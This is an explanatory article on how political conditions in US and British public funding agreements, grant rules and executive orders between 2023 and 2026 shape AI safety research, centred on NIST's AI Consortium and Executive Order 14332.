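# Political conditions on public funding and computing for AI safety research

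## What makes a funding condition political

A condition that researchers must accept in return for public support is political if its content comes from the current government's programme or if political appointees control its use. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent its partners in AI research a revised agreement that dropped the words "AI safety" and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". As Smith pointed out in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025), that phrase echoed an executive order from January 2025.

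The partners received no money from NIST under that agreement, and a new list of expected skills is a weaker measure than a ban on a subject. How political such a change is depends on the type of agreement, what it requires and who applies it. Funders also disagree about what counts as AI safety research. The field studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, including misaligned behaviour (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend), misuse, and unfair or misleading outputs, but funders differ on how many of these the term covers.

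### The public bodies

NIST is part of the US Commerce Department, and its AI work consists of research, testing, guidelines and standards, according to its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new AI models for safety and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI.

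The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of university computer science. It funds proposals from scientists, engineers and educators, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies the risks of advanced AI and makes grants to outside researchers. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) brings together the country's research councils and is Britain's largest public funder of research.

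### Four instruments

A grant is the most familiar form of support. Under US law, as published on the government site govinfo, its main purpose is to transfer "a thing of value" for a public purpose, rather than to buy a product or service for the agency's own use, and the agency does not expect to take a substantial part in the work. The agency can withdraw mainly the money it has not yet paid, so the payment schedule matters. According to AI Security Institute's *Grants*, UK AISI pays its grant holders monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, and considers a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. A team paid this way has already hired staff and spent money by the time the funder decides whether to release the next instalment.

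A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a US contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The statute (govinfo, *Title 15*) allows the laboratory to contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds". The partner may contribute money as well as people and equipment. Under a CRADA, the government can therefore withdraw access and collaboration, but it has no payments to stop.

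NIST uses CRADAs for its AI Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that began in 2024 with about 200 partners and later reached about 280, by FedScoop's count. Members help to write measurement methods and early drafts of technical standards. For many of them, this role is presumably the main benefit of membership, and they would lose it if NIST ended the agreement. Each organisation must also name in its CRADA everyone who contributes, even informally, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

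A compute allocation is a fixed amount of time on a public supercomputer. Operators usually measure it in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so a project that runs eight processors continuously for thirty days needs 5,760 GPU hours. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) exist to give researchers this time. Some funders also add computing to a grant, as the AI Security Institute may do case by case. The operator can withdraw unused hours. Losing them can harm a project more than losing an equal sum of money, because a training run that stops halfway may yield no usable result, and a university may have no other machine large enough to finish it.

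Under testing agreements, AI companies supply the government, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. In the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, the companies give the government access to major new models before and after release. They also collaborate with the institute on research into evaluating and reducing risks, and the institute planned to give each company feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's announcement. The government can withdraw its testers' time and expertise, along with any credibility an official test confers, while the company can withdraw the model. Of the four instruments, the government has the most to lose under this one if the other side withdraws.

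### Priorities, selection decisions and binding conditions

Complaints about political interference often conflate funding priorities, selection decisions and binding conditions. A funding priority is a funder's stated preference for certain topics. A selection decision is the choice of which applications win. A binding condition is a term the winner must follow after receiving the funding.

All of them appear in the Challenge Fund, which UK AISI opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The institute "particularly" welcomes proposals in its priority areas but also invites other ideas that bear on safe and secure AI. An applicant with an unlisted topic may have worse odds, but the list imposes no further duty if the application succeeds. Applicants first send an expression of interest, and those shortlisted write a full application with help from a member of the institute's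 staff called a Research Sponsor. Winners sign a Grant Funding Agreement and must then report against financial and other measures, attend regular meetings and reach their milestones in order to get paid.

A priority can become a condition while a proposal is being refined. The sponsor who helps refine it may steer it towards the institute's own interests, and the team then has to deliver the revised version it has promised. This need not be partisan, and researchers often want the advice.

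Termination clauses can make funding political more directly. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the government-wide rules for grants, and 41 other agencies and departments proposed rewriting those rules (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). One clause would let an agency end an award that "no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest", according to *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Suppose an agency makes a three-year grant for work on unfair outputs and drops that topic from its priorities after a year. Under the clause, it could stop the remaining two years of funding, whereas without the clause the change would affect only the next round of applicants. The agency's current priorities would therefore become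 an enforceable condition of grants it had already made.

### Four questions to ask of a condition

Whether a funding condition is political depends partly on whether it comes from standing law or from the current government's programme. Standing law can also serve political aims. The CRADA statute requires laboratory directors to prefer firms in the United States that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there, which is industrial policy. But Congress enacted that preference, it applies whichever party governs, and a president cannot remove it by order. An executive order binds agencies only until a later president revokes it. Regulations fall between the two in permanence, and they can incorporate clauses from executive orders. OMB took its proposed termination clause from a Trump executive order on grants, so if the rule takes effect, later administrations will inherit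 part of that administration's programme as a standing rule. Readers can therefore learn more from a clause's date and origin than from the title of the document that contains it.

A condition may also depend on the viewpoint or the result of the research. A simple check is to imagine the opposite finding. If two teams test whether a chatbot treats men and women differently and reach opposite conclusions, a requirement to keep the data for five years affects both equally, but a requirement to avoid "divisive" conclusions probably affects only one. Restrictions on a topic are harder to classify because they stop both teams before either has a result. A government may choose the topic because it expects unwelcome answers, even though the restriction looks neutral between viewpoints.

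Whether a funding condition is political depends largely on who decides and how much discretion they have. The CRADA statute allows an agency head or designee to reserve a 30-day period in which to reject or demand changes to an agreement negotiated by a government-run laboratory. The agency head must then explain the decision to the laboratory in writing, though the statute does not list acceptable reasons. The OMB proposal would allow more discretion by giving political appointees the final say on research grants, as Vergano reported in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (2026). NSF had planned to align its grantmaking with the proposal but retreated in November, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026).

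The person with formal authority over funding may not be the one who makes the decision. Federal records described in FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) show that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, initiated grant terminations across NSF. The records also indicate that the White House flagged awards to cut. Someone reading only the award terms would have assumed that NSF officials chose which grants to terminate.

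The remaining question is whether the condition applies beyond the funded work. A funder has an interest in how a team spends the grant, but a weaker claim over what its members do with other money or write for newspapers in their own time. A condition that applies more broadly can also affect far more people than the grant supports, for example when a university must accept it for every department to get funding for one laboratory's project.

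A condition's origin and who decides how it is applied determine whether it is political in the strict sense. Its viewpoint and reach better indicate how much it could damage research. For example, a statute that forbade scientists to publish unwelcome results would be a severe restriction even if it were fifty years old and no appointee had any say in applying it.

### Three invented examples

Suppose a university wins a grant to study whether AI models hide their mistakes, and the grant requires it to keep all receipts for three years and show them to an auditor on request. In another country, a new minister adds a sentence to every AI grant that forbids using the money to study political bias in chatbots. In a third case, a research institute joins a partnership with a government agency and finds that its staff must send any opinion article about AI to the agency's press office for approval.

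| | Audit rule | Ban on one topic | Duty to clear opinion articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing law or current programme? | Standing law | Current programme | Unclear: the agency wrote the term itself |
| Depends on viewpoint or result? | No | On topic; perhaps on expected results | Not on paper, but the press office reads the opinion before it decides |
| Who decides? | Auditors, by published standards | The minister, with staff judging borderline projects | The press office, with no stated criteria |
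| Reaches beyond the funded work? | No | No: other money may pay for the topic | Yes |

The audit rule is not political, but it could become so without any change to its wording. This would happen if the minister's office took over deciding which grants to audit and chose those whose findings had annoyed it.

The topic ban is plainly political, but its reach is modest because a researcher with charity funding can continue the work. Charity funding helps less when the work needs a supercomputer that only the state can provide.

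Clearance of opinion articles is the hardest case. No minister asked for it and it mentions no viewpoint, so on a strict reading it is political only if appointees control the press office. Yet it gives officials open-ended power over speech that the partnership did not pay for, and authors who expect a refusal may never submit a draft. In a real example, NIST tells members of its AI Consortium to forward the draft of any "external piece, such as an Op-Ed", which its staff then review with the public affairs office. The neighbouring answers deal with publicity about membership, so NIST may mean only articles about the consortium, but the instruction does not include that limit.

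### Why safety research is exposed

Unlike most research, safety research can disappoint a government by succeeding, because it often produces evidence that a system is dangerous or does not work as its maker promised. The government may be relying on the maker for economic growth or defence, and may use the system itself.

CAISI shows how this can become a practical problem. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre's findings could now be softened to suit the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has already stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had ceased to appear. ABC News noted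 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. An institution with so little money and no permanent director would find it hard to refuse a request from the White House.

The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. An AI testing body that works by voluntary agreement, by contrast, needs a company's cooperation to see a model before release and its own government's goodwill to keep operating, so either can put pressure on it.

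Disagreement over what counts as AI safety also exposes the field to political conditions. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, observed in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that people tend to speak of "safety" when a thing itself may be faulty, as with aircraft, and of "security" when they fear an attack. It also argued that some people had come to hear "AI safety" as including emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United States. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation (Fortune, 2025).

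The line between security problems and societal issues varies, even within one government, so one office may treat a model's falsehoods as a security problem while another treats them as a societal issue outside its remit. "AI fairness" was removed from the NIST consortium's list of skills in 2025, but the consortium's plans for 2026 include a group on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". The group will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that analysts can use language models with confidence.

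A government that wants less work on a topic can narrow a funder's definition of safety instead of banning the work. This is less visible because proposals on the excluded topic can fail at the selection stage, without any funding agreement containing a condition that a researcher could point to or contest.

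## Conditions on what is studied

NIST's AI Consortium is a well-documented case of a government changing the scope of AI safety research in an agreement its partners had already signed. NIST issued the consortium's terms in December 2023, under President Biden, and new versions in March 2025 and May 2026, under President Trump. During Trump's second term, the US and British safety institutes also dropped the word "safety" from their names, the White House told NIST to revise its main guidance on AI risk, and the president ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". A small edit to a list of research topics can affect research more than a new name does, because it can end a line of work.

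### The agreement of December 2023

NIST announced the consortium in November 2023, and the standard CRADA followed in December. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the consortium was meant to build a "new measurement science", meaning reliable and widely usable ways to test AI systems. These methods were intended to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly the most capable models.

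Members had to bring technical expertise in at least one of 17 areas. These included AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness, trustworthy AI, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), the ways people and AI systems work together, and socio-technical methods, which study a system along with the people and institutions around it. The other areas were AI governance, data documentation, metrology, system design, deployment, testing, explainability, workforce skills, psychometrics and economic analysis. The list showed which experts NIST wanted but did not oblige any member to study a given subject, so a company could join as an expert in data documentation and never work on fairness.

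The consortium divided its work among five groups: risk management for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The tasks NIST had set out in November included benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, guidance on red-teaming and tools for authenticating digital content. NIST also wanted research on how people make sense of AI in different settings.

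This first version also had a political origin. NIST described the project as "in service of the priorities and taskings" of Biden's executive order on AI from October 2023. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so the consortium lost the programme it had been founded to carry out, though its members' agreements stayed in force. Since the first version and the later ones all followed a president's programme, an objection to only the later ones would have to concern what they left out or how NIST imposed them.

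### How NIST can rewrite the terms

Members get no money from NIST, and each pays it $1,000 a year. If all of the roughly 280 members paid in full, the fees would total about $280,000, which is small for a programme of this size. Members stand to gain or lose influence over standards. A company whose testing method enters an early draft of a standard gains an advantage over rivals that must later adapt to it. A civil rights group that wants the same standard to include a fairness test can use the consortium to argue for one before the draft goes to the private bodies that adopt standards.

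Two clauses of the agreement limit members' influence. Under clause 3.6, the NIST official who manages the consortium has the final say over its working groups. Members can propose a group or argue for keeping one, but they cannot outvote the manager. Under clause 6.1, every member must accept the same amendment, and NIST may immediately remove any member that refuses.

The ordinary reason for uniform terms is that hundreds of organisations share data and draft methods in the consortium, which would be hard to run if each had negotiated its own rules on confidentiality or inventions. But under the clause, a university that joined in 2023 to work on fairness must accept the new terms or leave, possibly in the middle of a project. A member that signs can still study fairness outside the consortium with other funding.

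In its invitation to new members, updated in October 2026, NIST warns that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". Organisations that join now therefore openly accept that a change of government may change their work. The 2023 notice had no such warning, so the founding members had to infer this from the amendment clause.

### The revision of March 2025

NIST sent members the second version in early March 2025, and Will Knight reported on it in Wired. A repost of the story, *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, lists the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the expected skills. It also deleted passages that encouraged work on finding and fixing discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth, and that mentioned tools for authenticating content, tracking its provenance (where a file came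 from and how it has changed) and labelling synthetic content.

NIST instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". One working group was to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

Some later accounts made the change sound harsher. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that NIST instructed partner scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Wired described a narrower step, in which NIST removed the terms from its own agreement. Members can infer from the removal what NIST no longer wants from them, but the removal does not forbid them to use the words or study the subjects.

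Researchers who had worked with the institute were alarmed. One, who spoke to Wired anonymously for fear of reprisal, said the administration had removed safety, fairness, misinformation and responsibility "as things it values for AI", and expected algorithms that discriminate by income or other traits to go unchecked. Another asked what it even meant for humans to flourish. The first researcher's expectation was a prediction made within weeks of the new text, but the fear of reprisal suggests that at least one partner already thought open criticism was risky. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) describes a wider tension between the directive on ideological bias and NIST's long-guarded reputation as an apolitical scientific agency.

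Whether the new priority was itself slanted depends on what "ideological bias" means. Researchers can measure political slant neutrally, for example by asking a chatbot matched questions from the left and the right and comparing how often it refuses to answer. The slant may favor either side. Wired cited a 2021 study in which Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views. If "ideological bias" means slant in either direction, the request added a legitimate topic to the consortium's work.

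The administration's own definition of ideological bias was narrower. In July 2025 Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order defined such bias as diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". Evidence that a chatbot leaned to the right would show ideological bias in the ordinary sense, but would fall outside that definition. If NIST applied the same definition to the consortium, the priority would favour some findings over others. However, the order came four months after the agreement and governs purchasing, so it shows how the White House understood the term but not necessarily how NIST's staff did.

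The old and new priorities can also conflict in a single experiment. Suppose a team gives a hiring model job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and finds that some names score lower. This work was plainly in scope under the 2023 agreement. Under the 2025 text, one official might consider it a measurement of bias, and another might consider it part of the fairness work that NIST had just deleted. If the team then adjusted the model to close the gap, a critic could call the adjustment ideological. Members had no published definition to rely on in such a case.

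It is hard to tell whether the revision changed what the consortium did. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so there is little to compare from before and after March 2025. FedScoop described the May 2026 announcement as the first news of the consortium in some time. In July 2026 NIST told members that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies a lull, although NIST had described the research as ongoing in its official notice two months earlier. A long lull would have delayed work on the subjects the revision kept as well as those it removed, and may have mattered more than the deleted words.

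### The renamed consortium of May 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and presented the change as an expansion. NIST said the consortium would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of AI developed in the United States. FedScoop traced the new name and scope to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 policy programme.

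In 2026 NIST kept much of its 2023 wording but deleted some mentions of risk and safety. In 2023 it said it was expanding its work on AI measurement to manage the broad risks of AI, protect the public and the planet, reduce uncertainty in markets and encourage innovation. In 2026 its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, repeated the sentence almost word for word but gave innovation as the only reason. The consortium's methods previously had to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In the new notice, NIST (2026) referred only to "the development and use of AI".

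These edits matter less than the tasks, but they affect how an official would settle a dispute over scope. In 2023, a member who proposed a slow, expensive test for rare failures could have cited the consortium's stated purpose. Adoption has since become one of the consortium's goals, so an official could now reply that the test delays it.

In its press release, NIST told existing members that they too "must sign an amendment" accepting the new terms, though in the official notice it had written only that they "may be asked" to. By late July it had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active agreement. The amendment also restricts what members may say publicly about the consortium. A researcher who joins a member's team cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them.

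NIST now plans six task groups. The table matches them with the earlier groups by subject. NIST has not published a matching of its own, and some of the pairings are approximate.

| Group before 2025 | Nearest group in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Annotation for AI Risks & Validity, which will build tools for assessing risks and impacts | Partly kept |
| Synthetic content | None | Dropped as a group |
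| Capability evaluations | AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods, which will look for gaps in the science of evaluation | Kept, with a more general task |
| Red-teaming | None, though the group run with IARPA will study vulnerability to attack | Dropped as a group |
| Safety and security | None with the same breadth | Dropped as a group |
| Chemical and Biological Security, a task group additional to the five | Chemical and Biological Security | Restored |
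| None | Zero Drafts, which will write early versions of testing standards | Added |
| None | AI Documentation Cards, which will make templates for describing data, models and tests | Added |
| None | Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, run with IARPA | Added |

NIST restarted the chemical and biological group under the same administration that had deleted "AI safety" from the agreement. The group deals with one of the most serious forms of misuse, so its return suggests that the administration does not reject safety research altogether. The administration seems to support research on weapons and attacks but to be much less interested in discrimination and other social harms.

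The group that NIST will run with IARPA will again study bias and misinformation, this time for intelligence analysts. Its methods may be much the same as before, since a test for false statements works whoever reads the output. But analysts need to know whether a model has invented a source or reasoned badly from a report, while a tenant turned down by an automated screening system needs to know whether it treats people like them worse than others. The group's description does not commit it to studying the tenant's question.

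Work on synthetic content also partly returned. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among the consortium's focus areas, although NIST had removed that kind of work in March 2025. The list also includes cybersecurity, health care, law enforcement, privacy engineering and the monitoring of AI systems after release. Only NIST decides who may join any separate groups on national security. A focus area is weaker than a task group because it shows that a topic is welcome without assigning anyone to study it.

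By October 2026, NIST had cut its list of expected skills from 17 areas to 11. Besides safety, responsibility and fairness, it had dropped trustworthy AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, and it had added security vulnerabilities. A red-teaming expert can probably apply under the new heading, so for that person the change may be mostly one of label. Someone who studies how a benefits office uses an algorithm has no such obvious heading. That applicant could still claim expertise in testing or data documentation, but would have to present the research as mainly something else.

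### New names for the US and British institutes

Britain was the first to rename its institute. In February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and dropped bias and disinformation from the institute's remit. US Vice President JD Vance had said at the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, according to Fortune. The timing makes it plausible, but does not prove, that Britain wanted to move closer to American policy.

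When the British government changed the institute's name, it also listed the subjects that the institute would no longer pursue. The institute's Challenge Fund still invited research on "safe and secure AI", so a team studying whether a model pursues unintended aims could still apply, but one studying racial bias in a model's answers had good reason to seek funding elsewhere. Britain announced its exclusion publicly, before applicants had spent time on proposals, whereas NIST's partners learned of a similar one when they received a revised agreement.

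In February 2025, before the US AI Safety Institute was renamed, the Trump administration targeted it in mass dismissals of probationary employees, who are recent hires with weaker job protection. Axios reported that most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new. The dismissals did not appear to stem from a settled view of the institute's research. Fortune noted that Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing.

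When Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, he also restated its task. The centre was to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The evaluation of dangerous capabilities therefore continued, but the word "demonstrable" could narrow it. A tester can show today that a model helps a novice find a software flaw, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model would deceive its operators. An official who read the word strictly could put off research on deception until the danger had already appeared.

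The centre also gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and securing US dominance of international AI standards, which is closer to trade policy than to research. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that this aim put the international network of safety institutes in doubt because partners would have to follow American wishes, though it conceded that the earlier institute had also been a place for the United States to assert its dominance. A scientific body with a duty to resist foreign regulation has a conflict of interest when its tests reveal a flaw that a foreign regulator might act on. The original institute's tests could also embarrass American companies, but its stated tasks did not include shielding those companies from foreign rules.

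### The revision of NIST's risk framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance that helps organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. It was central to the first version of the consortium, whose members were to support safe and trustworthy AI "through the AI risk management framework". In its October 2026 invitation, NIST asks for the same models, data and products, but now to support the development of "super intelligence systems", and does not mention the framework.

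The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Brookings objected that this sounded like top-down censorship from an administration campaigning against "top-down ideological bias". The instruction comes from a political programme, but it applies to NIST's own document, so it restricts what the agency recommends and leaves outside researchers free to publish what they like.

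The instruction has produced little visible change so far. NIST says a revised version is "in progress" and still publishes excerpts of the 2023 text, with a note that the pages may change. Organisations can therefore keep using the original.

The revision's effect will depend on whether NIST deletes words or whole categories of risk. If it replaces "misinformation" with "false or misleading output", a company that follows the framework will probably run the same tests as before. But if it removes the category, a company that uses the framework as a checklist may never consider the problem. It is also odd that NIST is supposed to take misinformation out of its general guidance while its consortium studies the subject, under that name, for the intelligence services.

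### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

The latest change is to the name of the whole field. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in all official communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that he had hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders at lunch that day to discuss AI risks.

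NIST had retitled its main AI web page by the next afternoon, although many links beneath the title were still labeled "AI". NSF now describes itself as a major federal funder of "SI research". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some other agencies were still using "AI" in early December, even though Trump had called anyone who did not use the new term "the enemy".

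One NIST publication allows a fairly direct test of whether the order has changed any research, and there it seems to have changed only the term used for AI. In November 2026 the agency released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Maia Hamin and four co-authors, which classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. It continues an earlier NIST series that had "AI" in its number. The new edition refers to "SI systems" throughout its summary but still covers attackers who corrupt training data, trick a model into errors or extract private information from it. In the bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) pointed to a new index of attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision. That addition reflects a change in the technology and is unrelated to the order.

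The draft also shows how the term can spread beyond the US government. One co-author works at the British AI Security Institute, another at Northeastern University and a third at the company ElevenLabs. The order is addressed to federal agencies, so it does not bind these people in their own work. But a report they write with NIST is an official American document and uses the president's vocabulary.

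"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, and some safety researchers study how people could control such a system. If an agency now invites proposals on the "safety of super intelligence", an applicant cannot tell from the title alone whether it wants work on today's chatbots or on machines far more capable than people. The substitution also makes older documents harder to compare with newer ones. Six of the 11 skills on the consortium's current list contain the words "Super Intelligence", and a reader who noticed only the new vocabulary could easily miss that fairness and red-teaming are no longer on it.

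The order's legal effect is limited for now because it left existing legal definitions of AI unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). However, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. That period ended on 28 November. A definition that covered everything now called AI would keep the change cosmetic, but a narrower one could determine which projects count as research on the subject if agencies wrote it into their funding rules.

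## Powers to approve, change and end grants

Officials with wide discretion over individual grants can steer research without listing or banning any topic. Suppose a team could study either how a language model stores facts or whether it gives immigrants worse advice than citizens, and the government allows both subjects. The team guesses that the first project has a 2% chance each year of losing its grant for political reasons, and the second a 10% chance. The team would then have about a 94% chance of keeping the grant for three years with the first project and a 73% chance with the second. A professor with two doctoral students to pay might well choose the first project for that reason.

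A team may make that choice even if no grant is ever cancelled, and the funder will have no record of it because the team never submits the other proposal. Funders need some discretion, since projects fail and researchers occasionally commit fraud. The risk to research is greater when political appointees hold that discretion and can use it on grounds as broad as "priorities".

### Executive Order 14332

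President Trump gave appointees this kind of discretion on 7 August 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. The order covers discretionary grants, for which an agency chooses the recipients, so it applies to NSF's research grants. Each agency head must name a senior appointee to set up a review process. A senior appointee is a presidential appointee, a political member of the senior civil service or a high-ranking political aide.

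If NSF staff want to invite proposals on detecting deception in language models, an appointee, or someone the appointee designates, must first approve the call. Nobody outside the agency would probably notice a refusal, because no researcher would have applied yet.

If the call goes ahead, scientists can assess the applications much as before, and at least one expert in the field must review each proposal. Their recommendations are only advisory. The review panel or NSF's programme staff must discuss the applications with the appointee or designee before NSF makes an award. Appointees must use their "independent judgment" and may not "routinely defer" to anyone else's recommendations, so an appointee who approved the panel's ranking every time would break the order. But the order lets appointees delegate the task and does not specify to whom, so an agency could presumably give much of it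 to career scientists.

Awards must, "where applicable, demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". A team testing whether AI models help people make biological weapons could cite the administration's stated interest in biosecurity. A mathematician studying how AI systems might form goals may find no priority to cite, and the appointee would have to decide whether the requirement was "applicable".

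Trump also barred the use of grants to promote racial preferences, denial that sex is binary, illegal immigration or "anti-American values", which the order does not define. A researcher who wanted to test whether chatbots give transgender users worse medical advice could not be sure how an appointee would apply that list.

In the order's preamble, Trump complained of high university overheads, research that other scientists could not reproduce, and an application process that favours those who can afford expert help. He also complained that NSF had spent millions on "AI-powered social media censorship tools", the only AI research the order mentions. The preamble does not bind anyone, but an appointee who read it would probably hesitate to approve a proposal to detect misinformation automatically. Under other parts of the order, agencies should spread grants beyond "repeat players" and support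 some work whose results may come only in the longer term. This could help safety researchers, such as a small group with a speculative idea about alignment.

After the award, appointees must review grants every year for progress and for consistency with the agency's priorities. Agencies must also have a way to hold accountable the officials who chose the grants. A programme officer therefore has a personal reason to avoid a project that a later appointee may dislike.

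Trump also told agencies to include termination for convenience in all future discretionary grants. This lets an agency end a grant without showing that the recipient broke its terms. Agencies must add it to existing grants too, as far as the law permits, and the termination may be "immediate". Where practicable, recipients must also get the agency's approval before drawing money for a project and must explain each request in writing. An official could slow a project by querying these requests, without ending the grant.

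### The older power to end a grant

Agencies could already end some grants that no longer fit their priorities before Trump signed the order. The Congressional Research Service traces the history in *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). When OMB first issued its common rules for federal grants in 2013, an agency could end a grant unilaterally only if the recipient had failed to comply with its terms. In August 2020, during Trump's first term, OMB also allowed agencies to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". OMB kept that ground when it revised the rules in 2024, under President Biden.

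NSF quickly adopted the new ground, which has been in its grant conditions since at least November 2020. In a summary of changes, NSF wrote that it had updated its termination article to "emphasize" this power, which applied "to the greatest extent authorized by law". Some agencies' grants may not have contained the clause. Trump's order gave agencies 30 days to report the approximate percentage of funding in their active discretionary awards that carried such termination provisions.

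The wording leaves room for dispute about which priorities count. If an agency's priorities change partway through a grant, the university can argue that the project still serves the goals it was chosen to serve. The agency can answer that "no longer" plainly allows for such a change. OMB's proposed rule of May 2026 would settle the matter in the agency's favour. According to *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials would judge an award by priorities and the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination".

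The proposal would also let an agency end a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest, and the priorities ground would become just one example of such an interest. The Congressional Research Service noted that the proposal would add a power to suspend grants on the same basis. Suspension can do nearly as much harm as termination, since a university may not be able to pay a postdoctoral researcher for four months while an agency decides.

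NSF's existing power to terminate grants may be legally weaker than its award terms suggest. In 2014 NSF adopted OMB's rules as its own regulation, which it has never updated. According to CRS, courts usually read a reference to a specific regulation to mean the text as it stood when the reference was adopted. A court could therefore conclude that NSF's regulation still contains the 2013 rule, which let an agency terminate a grant unilaterally only for non-compliance. NSF could reply that it added the newer ground for termination to its award terms, and that it didn't need a regulation to do so because federal rulemaking law exempts grants.

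### What had taken effect by December 2026

OMB has not been able to finish its rule. *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (OMB, 2026) justified the proposal by arguing that agencies had used grants between 2021 and 2024 to promote a "woke" agenda. Its evidence included a Senate committee report which found that 27% of new NSF grants in 2024 supported diversity initiatives or "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29% in 2021. Those percentages depend heavily on how the committee labelled each grant. The proposal drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue, according to *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (Krawzak, Roll Call, 2026).

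Congress then passed a temporary funding law that forbids OMB to finalise the rule or anything substantially similar up to and including 11 December 2026. Trump signed it on 2 September. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The votes are a poor measure of opposition to the rule, because the same law kept the government open.

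In mid-November Congress still had to decide whether to extend the block on the OMB rule, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026). The campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warned that none of the proposed funding bills would extend it. Without an extension, OMB could finalise the rule from 12 December.

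The block applies to OMB's rule but leaves Trump's order in force, so agencies can still change their own terms. NASA has already given itself the power to end awards for convenience and limited how recipients draw down money, according to the University of Maine's notice to its researchers, *NASA Updates Grant & Cooperative Agreement Terms and Conditions (GCAT)*. The changes took effect immediately.

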